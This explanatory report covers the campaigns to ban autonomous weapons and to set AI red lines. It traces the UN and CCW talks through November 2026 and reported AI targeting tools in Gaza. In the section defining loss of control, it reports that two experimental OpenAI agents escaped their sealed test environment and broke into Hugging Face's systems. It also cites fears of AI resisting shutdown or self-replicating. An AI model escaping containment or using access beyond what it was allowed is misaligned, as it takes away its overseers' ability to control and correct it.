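# The campaign to ban autonomous weapons and the campaigns for red lines against losing control of AI

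## What the two campaigns ask for

Since 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations called Stop Killer Robots has campaigned for a treaty on weapons that find and attack targets without a person giving the order. More recently, and especially since 2025, other groups have asked the same governments to forbid AI that people could no longer control. Supporters and critics disagree about whether campaigns about a future catastrophe have pushed aside the campaign about weapons already in use, or whether the two can help each other. The complaint of neglect dates back to at least 2024, when Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues wrote in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons had lately received little attention compared with superintelligent AI, although the danger from weapons rests on fewer assumptions about where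 the technology is going. In September 2026, after weeks of public alarm about an AI apocalypse, the interviewer in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* made the same point by recalling three Ukrainian civilians whom an AI-guided drone had killed that summer.

### The terms

An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It doesn't have to be sophisticated. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who has called for a ban, gave Jacobin the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition. A crew fires it towards an area where the enemy may switch on an air-defence radar. The Harpy flies around until a radar comes on, then crashes into it, without anyone choosing the particular radar or the moment of attack.

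The drone that killed the three Ukrainians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 fits the definition less clearly. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), its Russian operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew with no link to any operator, steered by a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim," Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) calls it the first reported use of such a weapon against civilians. Sparrow is less sure that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the kind of target and the petrol station.

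An *AI decision-support system* proposes people or places to attack and leaves the decision to a human. For example, software might compile a list of suspected fighters from surveillance data for an officer to approve or strike out name by name. Critics of the newer campaigns often cite software of this type that Israel used to select targets in Gaza. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not cover software that leaves the last step to an officer, however brief the officer's review. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warns that large language models are becoming normal in targeting, both in autonomous weapons and in decision-support systems.

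*Meaningful human control* is the standard that a person must understand, decide on and be able to stop a use of force. Its exact content is disputed. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) divides it into components that can be checked: whether the operator understands how the system works, whether the system is predictable and lets the operator intervene, and whether there are limits on area, time and types of target. The Phalanx gun, which defends American warships against missiles, roughly illustrates such limits because it fires at a narrow class of objects close to the ship. A drone that could search a whole province for days and attack anything its software classified as hostile would fail nearly all of these checks.

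*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Gordon (2026), in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones*, describes a small example from the summer of 2026. Two experimental OpenAI agents, whose hacking ability the company was testing, escaped from their sealed test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The newer campaigns fear a larger loss of control, in which nobody could stop the system afterwards. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, compares such a system with the nuclear weapons he once helped to oversee. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), he argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, replicate itself or resist being shut down, and that a superintelligent system could do all three.

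A *red line* is an agreed prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that, in the view of those who agree to it, no benefit could justify. The plainest example is that no AI may decide to launch a nuclear weapon, a principle the American and Chinese heads of state accepted in 2024. People outside the newer campaigns also use the phrase. *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, from UN News, reports that in 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross committee asked for "clear international red lines" on autonomous weapons and wanted states to conclude a treaty by 2026. AI companies use the phrase for limits that they set themselves and can drop on their own. Khlaaf argues that the attention given to these corporate red lines draws scrutiny away from a more basic fault, which is that generative AI makes things up and is too inaccurate for targeting.

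### Lines on use and lines on behaviour

A *use red line* forbids using AI for a certain purpose, while a *behaviour red line* forbids making or running AI that acts in a certain way. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, illustrates the difference with impersonation. Under a use red line, a fraudster who uses a model to copy someone's voice breaks the rule, but the model itself stays lawful. Under a behaviour red line, the developer must build a system that never passes itself off as human, even if a user tells it to.

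Use lines bind whoever deploys or operates the system, and a state can enforce them after the fact, as it enforces most criminal law. Behaviour lines mainly bind the developer, who would have to show before release that the system will not cross them, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that the probability of failure is very low before switching it on. The article argues that this proof is needed before release because fines and prison sentences cannot deter a behaviour that ends in irreversible loss of control. It also acknowledges that developers probably cannot prove this about today's large language models.

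Autonomous weapons are classed among the uses. This is reasonable but imperfect, because the treaty that the weapons campaign wants would also forbid developing and producing certain systems, so it would bind manufacturers as well as armies.

### The treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants

The Stop Killer Robots coalition formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. Human Rights Watch, which had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, coordinated it until 2021. Its *About Us* page now reports more than 300 member organisations working in over 75 countries.

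Stop Killer Robots' policy starts from a deliberately broad definition of an autonomous weapon: any system that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor inputs, where the sensors, not a person, determine the specific object and the exact time and place of attack. This definition covers the Zaporizhzhia drone despite Sparrow's doubt about it. People chose propane tanks as the target category and pointed the drone at a petrol station, but software determined what it flew at and when.

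The coalition wants to ban only two groups of the systems that its proposed rules would cover. The first is weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, for instance because nobody can limit where or for how long they operate, or because the type of target can change during the mission without a person's approval. The second is weapons that target people, even with a human in control. The argument for this second ban is mainly moral. The coalition holds that a machine that processes people through sensors reduces them to objects, and that this degrades soldiers as much as civilians. A sentry gun that detected human body heat to find its targets would therefore be illegal even with an attentive operator, while a gun that targeted incoming missiles could remain legal.

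All other autonomous weapons would be subject to rules, which the coalition calls positive obligations. Users would have to understand how the weapon works and the setting in which they mean to use it well enough to predict its effects. Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the coalition, also wants a general duty to keep meaningful human control over any use of force, which is meant to cover technologies the drafters did not foresee. It wants the treaty to apply to police as well as armies. It counted at least 129 countries in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, but they do not yet have a mandate to do so. A UN review conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 without one, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition.

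Decision-support systems fall outside this design because a human gives the command, but the coalition has begun to extend its work towards them. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* keeps the treaty as the primary objective but describes new work on a "pipeline of harm". This pipeline runs from the collection of personal data without consent, through algorithms that can end up targeting individuals, to the weapon itself.

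### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in New York on 22 September 2025. Three bodies organised it: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which started it, The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), lists more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. By July 2026, more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations had signed. Signatories include Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical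 weapons inspectorate. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but their chief executives did not, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reports.

The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers are more modest on the campaign's website, where they suggest that by then the UN General Assembly could take up a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a statement launching them. Either step would start a treaty process, but an enforceable ban would still be some way off.

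The red lines campaign leaves the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats and endorses none in particular, but it gives examples of uses and behaviours that could be prohibited. The uses include mass surveillance, handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, and weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. The examples on behaviour include a ban on unauthorised self-replication and a "termination principle", which would forbid developing AI that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it. The weapons example covers roughly half of what Stop Killer Robots asks for and has no separate ban on targeting people.

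Both this openness and the choice of vocabulary were meant to attract signatures. A reader commenting on *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the organisers' announcement on the forum LessWrong, regretted that the text did not mention human extinction. The organisers replied that they had hesitated over the word and left it out because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead of losing "meaningful human control", which they regard as the step before most of the worst outcomes and which early readers had found more concrete. The weapons campaign had been using that phrase for years, but the Global Call applies it to advanced AI in general, where it may not mean the same thing.

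### The statement on superintelligence

A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a much shorter and blunter demand. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The statement had 71,390 signatures in July 2026. Bengio and Hinton signed this too, along with people who rarely support the same cause, such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

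The scope of the ban depends on how superintelligence is defined, and the institute has given two definitions. In the preamble, it means systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. In the institute's account for the press, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the threshold is "most" tasks, which is noticeably lower. Under either definition, the ban would apply to building a system above a certain level of ability, regardless of how anyone used it, and would not stop AI research as a whole. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the signatories, says the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), read it as forbidding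 any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, and expected that a reasonable version would not slow AI development much for the next few years.

None of the autonomous weapons described above comes close to that threshold, so a treaty that enacted the statement word for word would not change the legal status of the Harpy or the Zaporizhzhia drone. The treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants would not address OpenAI's escaped agents.

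### Where the campaigns overlap

The demands have little in common on paper, but the campaigns are connected. The Global Call has included autonomous weapons among its examples since the first day. Its organisers report that autonomous weapons came up again at all six workshops held afterwards, as one of six areas of concern. Because weapons were already on the published list, this is weaker evidence of independent agreement than the organisers suggest. The Future of Life Institute works on both causes. Its president, Max Tegmark, condemned the result as "an empty agreement" when the Geneva conference failed in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) quotes him alongside the director of Stop Killer Robots.

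That makes it hard to accuse the newer campaigners of ignoring autonomous weapons altogether, but critics can still object that they use their influence on other issues. Autonomous weapons appear in the Global Call's list of examples, which the organisers say may not reflect every signatory's views, but not in the text that people signed. The interest has not been mutual either, since none of the twelve organisations on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots, which include Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, was on the Global Call's list of signatory organisations in July 2026.

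Some critics hold that the campaigns for AI red lines took attention and political effort away from AI that already helps to kill people. Others argue that the two campaigns should work together because both defend human control over machines and success for either would make the other's treaty easier to win. A third group would keep them apart because the dangers and remedies differ. Some sceptics, such as Kyle Bogosian on the Effective Altruism Forum, dispute the case for banning autonomous weapons.

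## The UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

### From a scientists' committee to the UN agenda

The treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants began as an academic proposal. In September 2009 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, who later doubted that the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous. At the time, most public debate about military robots concerned remotely piloted drones. The committee wanted governments to discuss limits before armies removed the pilot.

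The committee had expertise but little political influence. Human Rights Watch and its partners knew how to lobby for a weapons treaty, and in April 2013 they launched the campaign in London with the committee as a founding member. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked the Human Rights Council in Geneva for a moratorium, under which states would suspend work on such weapons until they had agreed on rules.

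Governments soon moved the subject from human rights to disarmament. In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) accepted a French proposal to hold an informal meeting of experts the following spring. The CCW dates from 1980 and is a short general treaty with separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as mines or incendiary bombs. States can add a protocol when a new weapon worries them, as they did in 1995 for lasers designed to blind soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross often cites that protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before it spreads.

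Informal meetings went on for three years, and in 2015 thousands of AI researchers backed a ban in an open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised. The review conference of December 2016 then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. The principles created no new obligations, and the next review conference, in December 2021, closed without a mandate to negotiate any.

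States kept the group going but limited its mandate. In November 2023, they instructed it to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument" while leaving open what kind of instrument this would be (reproduced in United Nations, 2025). The group could therefore write down what a treaty might contain without committing states to adopt one.

### How one state can stop a mandate

The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal passes if no state objects. Suppose Austria proposes a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The chair circulates a draft and, after debate, asks whether any delegation objects. If 127 delegations stay silent and one objects, the draft fails, and the majority cannot call a vote. The chair can only reword the draft until the objecting state no longer objects.

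The states need consensus to adopt the agenda and rules of procedure at the start of a conference, to give the expert group a mandate, to adopt the group's report, and to turn that report into a mandate for negotiations. Any protocol they negotiated would also need consensus. A state that opposes the effort can object at any of these stages, even if it raised no objection earlier.

Objections also shape texts even when no one formally raises them. A chair who knows that Russia will reject the word "negotiate" has a reason to remove it before the final session. Most of the disputes in 2026 were about single words for this reason, and the texts that survived were weaker than most states wanted. In *Killer robots UN vote should spur action treaty* (2024), Human Rights Watch accuses a handful of major military powers of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block proposals for a binding instrument.

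A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols but can choose which, so Russia could let other states write a protocol on autonomous weapons and then decline to join it. But a protocol adopted under UN auspices would still put pressure on states outside it, because it would give other governments, courts and arms buyers a standard by which to judge Russian weapons. Blocking the mandate prevents this standard from being created.

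The consensus rule has defenders besides the states that use it to block proposals. A protocol that the United States, Russia, China and Israel all allowed to pass would cover the armies most likely to build these weapons, while a treaty they rejected might bind mainly countries without them. Britain calls the CCW uniquely suited to the subject because it brings military and legal experts together.

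### The General Assembly resolutions

Supporters of a treaty went to the UN General Assembly because no state has a veto there. Each of the 193 members has one vote. Disarmament resolutions go first to the Assembly's First Committee, usually in late October or early November, and then to the full Assembly in December. The two vote counts differ slightly because some delegations miss one of the votes. In 2024, five states that had not voted in favor in the committee, including Botswana and Grenada, did so in the full Assembly, raising the count from 161 to 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

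These resolutions don't bind anyone, however large the majority. Computer Weekly explains that only Security Council resolutions can be binding, while the Assembly's resolutions express an opinion and set out what should happen next. But the Assembly can give work to the UN itself by asking the Secretary-General for a report or convening a meeting, as the first two resolutions on autonomous weapons did.

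In 2022, 70 states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly's First Committee. Resolution 78/241 followed in 2023. It asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments and to report on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical questions. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) notes that the Red Cross and the arms industry could also comment. The text did not call for negotiations, but its opponents still contested it, and the committee had to hold eleven separate votes on individual provisions before approving the whole by 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the opponents. China, Israel, Iran and Türkiye were among the abstainers. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December 2023 with 152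 votes in favour.

Resolution 79/62 of December 2024 set up new talks, held in New York in 2025 and open to every UN member. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) points out that these talks let more than 60 UN members that do not belong to the CCW take part for the first time. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, a total that Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) calls a record. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

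The third text, resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), called on the CCW's parties in Geneva to work towards completing their set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". Its preamble affirms that both human rights law and the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. The application of human rights law became a point of dispute in the CCW a year later. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' press release, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), lists the six votes against as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States.

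| Resolution | What it asked for | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A report by the Secretary-General | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour |
| 79/62 (2024) | Talks in New York open to all states | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | Completion of the CCW text, with a view to negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

Support was already close to its maximum in the first year, so the vote totals are a poor measure of progress. The content of the resolutions changed more, from a request for a report to an explicit mention of negotiations. The group of opponents also changed more than the totals did. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and Israel abstained on the first, but both voted no in 2025. India, which voted no in 2023, neither voted no nor abstained in 2025. Poland was the only member of the European Union to abstain.

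In June 2026 the Red Cross asked states for a fourth resolution to reaffirm the urgency of starting negotiations. The First Committee has probably approved such a resolution since then. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a total that matches none of the six earlier votes in the committee or the Assembly, so the total most likely comes from the committee vote of autumn 2026. It doesn't show whether the United States voted no again.

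### Two neighbouring resolutions

On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly adopted two other texts on AI and weapons, which are easy to confuse with 80/57. Resolution 80/58 concerns military AI in general, including much that is unrelated to autonomous weapons, such as software for logistics or intelligence. The Netherlands introduced it and, according to a United Nations transcript, described three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 as its main new element. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States against.

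The United States opposed even this modest programme. Its delegation warned that the programme "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with central control over a critical technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* connects this opposition with President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. The same objection would apply to almost any international rule on AI.

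The other text, 80/56, called for human control and oversight of the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that contain AI. It passed with 118 votes in favour, far fewer than the related resolutions, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States opposed it. The resolution went further than the 2024 understanding between the United States and China, because it covered the whole command and communications system rather than only launch decisions.

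### The appeal of August 2026

On 25 August 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their 2023 appeal for a treaty by the end of 2026. No negotiations were under way. They wrote that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. They described the November review conference as the clearest path available towards binding rules.

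*UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reported that the appeal did not ask for a total ban. Two months earlier, the ICRC's short advocacy paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* had set out the Red Cross's proposal, which would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limit the rest. The Red Cross calls this the two-tier approach, and it is close to what Stop Killer Robots asks for.

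The two organisations were less clear about whether the weapons were already in use. The Red Cross paper calls them "already a reality", but Keaten notes that neither the UN nor the Red Cross had confirmed their use on a battlefield. The definition may partly explain this. The Harpy has existed for decades and counts as autonomous under a broad definition, but it is much harder to confirm that a machine has selected a human target in combat.

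### The text agreed in September

The expert group met for its last session from 31 August to 4 September. It had spent 30 days in formal meetings since 2024, most of them on a "rolling text", a draft that the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. By the end of 2025, 46 states had endorsed moving to negotiations on the basis of the draft. Another 26 joined in March 2026, many of them through a statement by the African group, and four more in September, when Brazil spoke for 47 countries. That made 76 states, 70 of which belong to the CCW, a majority of its 128 parties.

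This count comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), which Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of Stop Killer Robots, compiled from public statements. The 76 states had endorsed versions of the draft under discussion between May 2025 and the first day of the final session. The group then changed the draft during its last week, so those states had not endorsed the text it finally adopted.

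The group adopted its report by consensus at a session dated Friday 4 September, which ran into the early hours of Saturday. The agreed elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapons system is, the first time the group had agreed on a description. They affirm that human judgment and control are necessary for complying with the law, and they restrict systems that cannot comply with it. Others cover reducing risks over a weapon's life cycle and responsibility when something goes wrong. In den Bosch called the result monumental, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week.

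Human Rights Watch was less impressed and listed the changes that Russia, the United States and some others had insisted on. The final version omits the draft's references to the design and development of weapons, its mention of ethical considerations, and the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability". It also refers only to international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict, while the draft had referred to international law as a whole.

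Some of these cuts affect the campaign's central demands. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable weapons, which will be harder to draft from a text that no longer mentions predictability. Humanitarian law applies in war, so the narrower wording leaves out police forces, which Human Rights Watch wants the treaty to cover. Without design and development, the text would apply mainly to the soldiers who use a weapon and little to the company that builds it. Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

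Austria, one of the most persistent supporters of a treaty, made a similar assessment at the preparatory meeting. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the outcome fell well below Austrian expectations. He still wanted the outcome to serve as the basis for a negotiating mandate, and he warned that another mandate only for discussion would not settle anything.

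Russia asked for this kind of mandate. It welcomed the report and wanted the expert group to continue as a forum for discussion, but saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions. Its delegate agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but said each state should decide what form that control takes. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. In its statement, Britain praised the consensus and did not mention binding rules.

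Nearly every government accepts the phrase "human control", but a treaty would have to set the minimum that it requires, such as how long a weapon may search for targets before a person must review the mission. Russia rejects a common minimum, so agreement on the phrase means less than it seems to.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) includes a personal account by Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Rauf says that Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. He also says that the states never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and conducted the whole week informally. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots'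 by 2028* (2026) describes less disruption, reporting that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings.

In a video message, Guterres asked the delegates to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol under the CCW. Halfway through the week, the campaign published a count under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the same 98 more carefully, as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one.

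The various counts of supportive states measure different things. Automated Decision Research has recorded 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument, including countries outside the CCW. The 98 were states that took a favourable position around the time of the conference. The 76 had committed themselves to negotiating on the basis of the expert group's draft, although a few of them had never explicitly said that the result should be binding. The figure of 130 therefore overstates how many governments were ready to start negotiating in Geneva.

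Support for a binding instrument also looks weaker in the meetings than in the worldwide count. Automated Decision Research found that 26 countries made at least five statements each during the formal sessions of March 2026. Thirteen of them supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had declared no position. Russia spoke more often than any other country.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, which states could adopt faster and revise as the technology changed, but could also ignore without breaking the law. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. It cited one of its earlier papers, in which it had asked the expert group to balance humanitarian concerns against the defence interests of states.

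The Russian argument has some force. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon and requires commanders to call off an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians. These rules still bind a commander who uses an autonomous weapon. Supporters of a treaty reply that the drafters of these rules had people in mind and that, without a specific agreement, states can interpret the rules differently. If a munition searches an area for two days, one army might hold that its commander met the duty to protect civilians by checking the area before launch, while another might hold that the check was out of date after an hour. Both would cite the same treaties, and no agreed text settles which is right.

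The delegates argued over a handful of words until after 4 a.m. on Saturday. They agreed on a mandate for the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Rauf notes that the mandate uses "elaborate" rather than "negotiate" and that the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was removed at Russia's insistence. States will decide only at the end of the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

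This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which required the group to formulate elements of an instrument; the group now has to produce the instrument itself. The states have accepted that there should be a finished document of some kind, but they have not agreed that it should forbid anything. The consensus rule still applies, so any one of the 128 states can block the document's adoption in 2028.

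### The dispute over the outcome

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament. In Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry argues that the consensus rule prevented immediate agreement on the binding mandate that most states wanted. It points out that all the main military powers accepted the compromise, which the Swiss and Peruvian ambassadors worked out together, but concedes that the main work still lies ahead. Thöni told reporters that "multilateral diplomacy can still deliver concrete results".

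The Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots criticised the diluted mandate for delaying any ban on weapons that target people. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Other non-governmental organisations described the result as the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). An unnamed diplomat from a country that supports new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

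The two sides agree on most of the facts but judge the result by different standards. The Swiss compare it with what Russia and the United States would have allowed. By that standard the presidency achieved something, because Russia had asked in September for a forum for discussion but accepted a mandate to draft. The critics compare the result with the deadline that Guterres and the Red Cross set in 2023, which the conference missed, and with the speed at which armies are acquiring the weapons. The Swiss defence is valid but limited, and in making it the Swiss also concede the critics' main complaint, because they attribute the outcome to a rule that will still be in force in 2028.

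Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider moving the talks out of the CCW. The precedent is the Oslo Process, which Norway started in 2007 after the CCW had failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions. Governments that wanted a ban finished negotiating one the following year, without Russia, China or the United States. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same, but several of the leading producers would probably not sign it. Rauf expects the decision to depend on whether the drafting in 2027 and 2028 produces anything meaningful and, if it doesn't, on whether the majority has the political will to change venue.

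## Reported AI targeting in Gaza and Iran

The text that the expert group adopted in Geneva in September 2026 concerns weapons, but the best-documented use of AI in recent killing is software that proposed people and buildings for Israeli officers to attack in Gaza. The war there began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking some 250 hostages. Much of what the public knows about the software comes from two investigations by +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its partner, Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, and *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. The reporters did not name any of them.

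### What each tool does

The Gospel, *Habsora* in Hebrew, proposes physical targets such as buildings and tunnels. In December 2024 The Washington Post described it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms that lets soldiers search "the pool", a shared intelligence store of intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said such tools did a week's work in half an hour.

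According to +972 Magazine, Lavender gives almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learns which characteristics known members share and looks for them in everyone else's records. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, can raise a person's score. Officers choose the score above which someone becomes a potential target.

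Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that the method is "positive unlabelled learning", or something close to it. An ordinary classifier would learn from examples of both militants and civilians. In positive unlabelled learning, the developers have a list of people they believe to be militants and a large population they haven't labelled. The software looks for people who resemble those on the list. It has no confirmed civilians to learn from, so it can easily mistake a rescue worker who makes many calls at odd hours for a fighter. Human Rights Watch says the process relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork".

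Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people officers have already marked and sends an alert when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home.

### From phone records to a strike

Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described how the army targeted junior suspects in the first weeks of the war. When Lavender scored a man above the threshold, for example because his phone records resembled those of known militants, an officer listened to a recording to check that the voice was male. The army assumed that the armed wings had no women and that a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The officer then entered the man in Where's Daddy?, which sent an alert when his phone reached the family home, and the officer marked the house for bombing.

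Another program estimates how many civilians are in the house. It takes the number of people who lived there before the war and reduces it by the share of the neighbourhood that seems to have fled, so a house of ten in a half-empty district counts as five. If the estimate is within the permitted limit, the air force can bomb the house. Three officers said the air force used unguided bombs for junior suspects to save more expensive bombs.

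One source told +972 Magazine about a strike that missed its target. Intelligence staff understood that the man was at home at 8 p.m., but the air force did not bomb the house until 3 a.m. By then he had moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the building that was bombed. The source did not mention whether Lavender had first flagged the man, but a better classifier would not have helped, because the information about his location was seven hours old.

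*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reports a similar case from November 2023. The target was a money changer with links to Islamic Jihad, and again no one had checked his location in the seven hours before the strike. It killed two women, but he survived.

The military also used AI to locate people it had already identified. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* describes the search for Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander whom Israeli intelligence could not at first find. Engineers in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, added AI to a roughly ten-year-old listening tool, and the military used it to work out his position from intercepted calls. Senior Israelis then had to decide how many bystanders they would put at risk to kill him.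 The strike on 31 October 2023 killed Biari and, according to Ynet, about 50 other Hamas members. Kingsley cites an estimate from the monitoring group Airwars that the strike killed at least 125 people besides Biari. The two counts may overlap.

### Where the figures come from

The best-known figures differ a great deal in how well the evidence supports them.

| Figure | Reported by | Source |
|---|---|---|
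| 100 new targets a day from the Gospel, in 2021 | +972 Magazine | Aviv Kochavi, former chief of staff, in a press interview |
| 37,000 people marked by Lavender at its peak | +972 Magazine | Four unnamed officers |
| Errors in about 10 per cent of cases | +972 Magazine | Unnamed officers, describing an internal check |
| 20 seconds of review per person | +972 Magazine | One unnamed officer, on his own practice |
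| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior suspect | +972 Magazine | Two unnamed officers, one for each number |
| Up to 20 civilians at risk in each strike | Kingsley | A military order, verified with officers |
| More than 100 civilians for a senior commander | +972 Magazine, Kingsley | Unnamed officers |

Kochavi was the only source who gave his name, and he was talking about an earlier war. He said analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. His comparison suggests how fast the Gospel worked but not how accurate it was.

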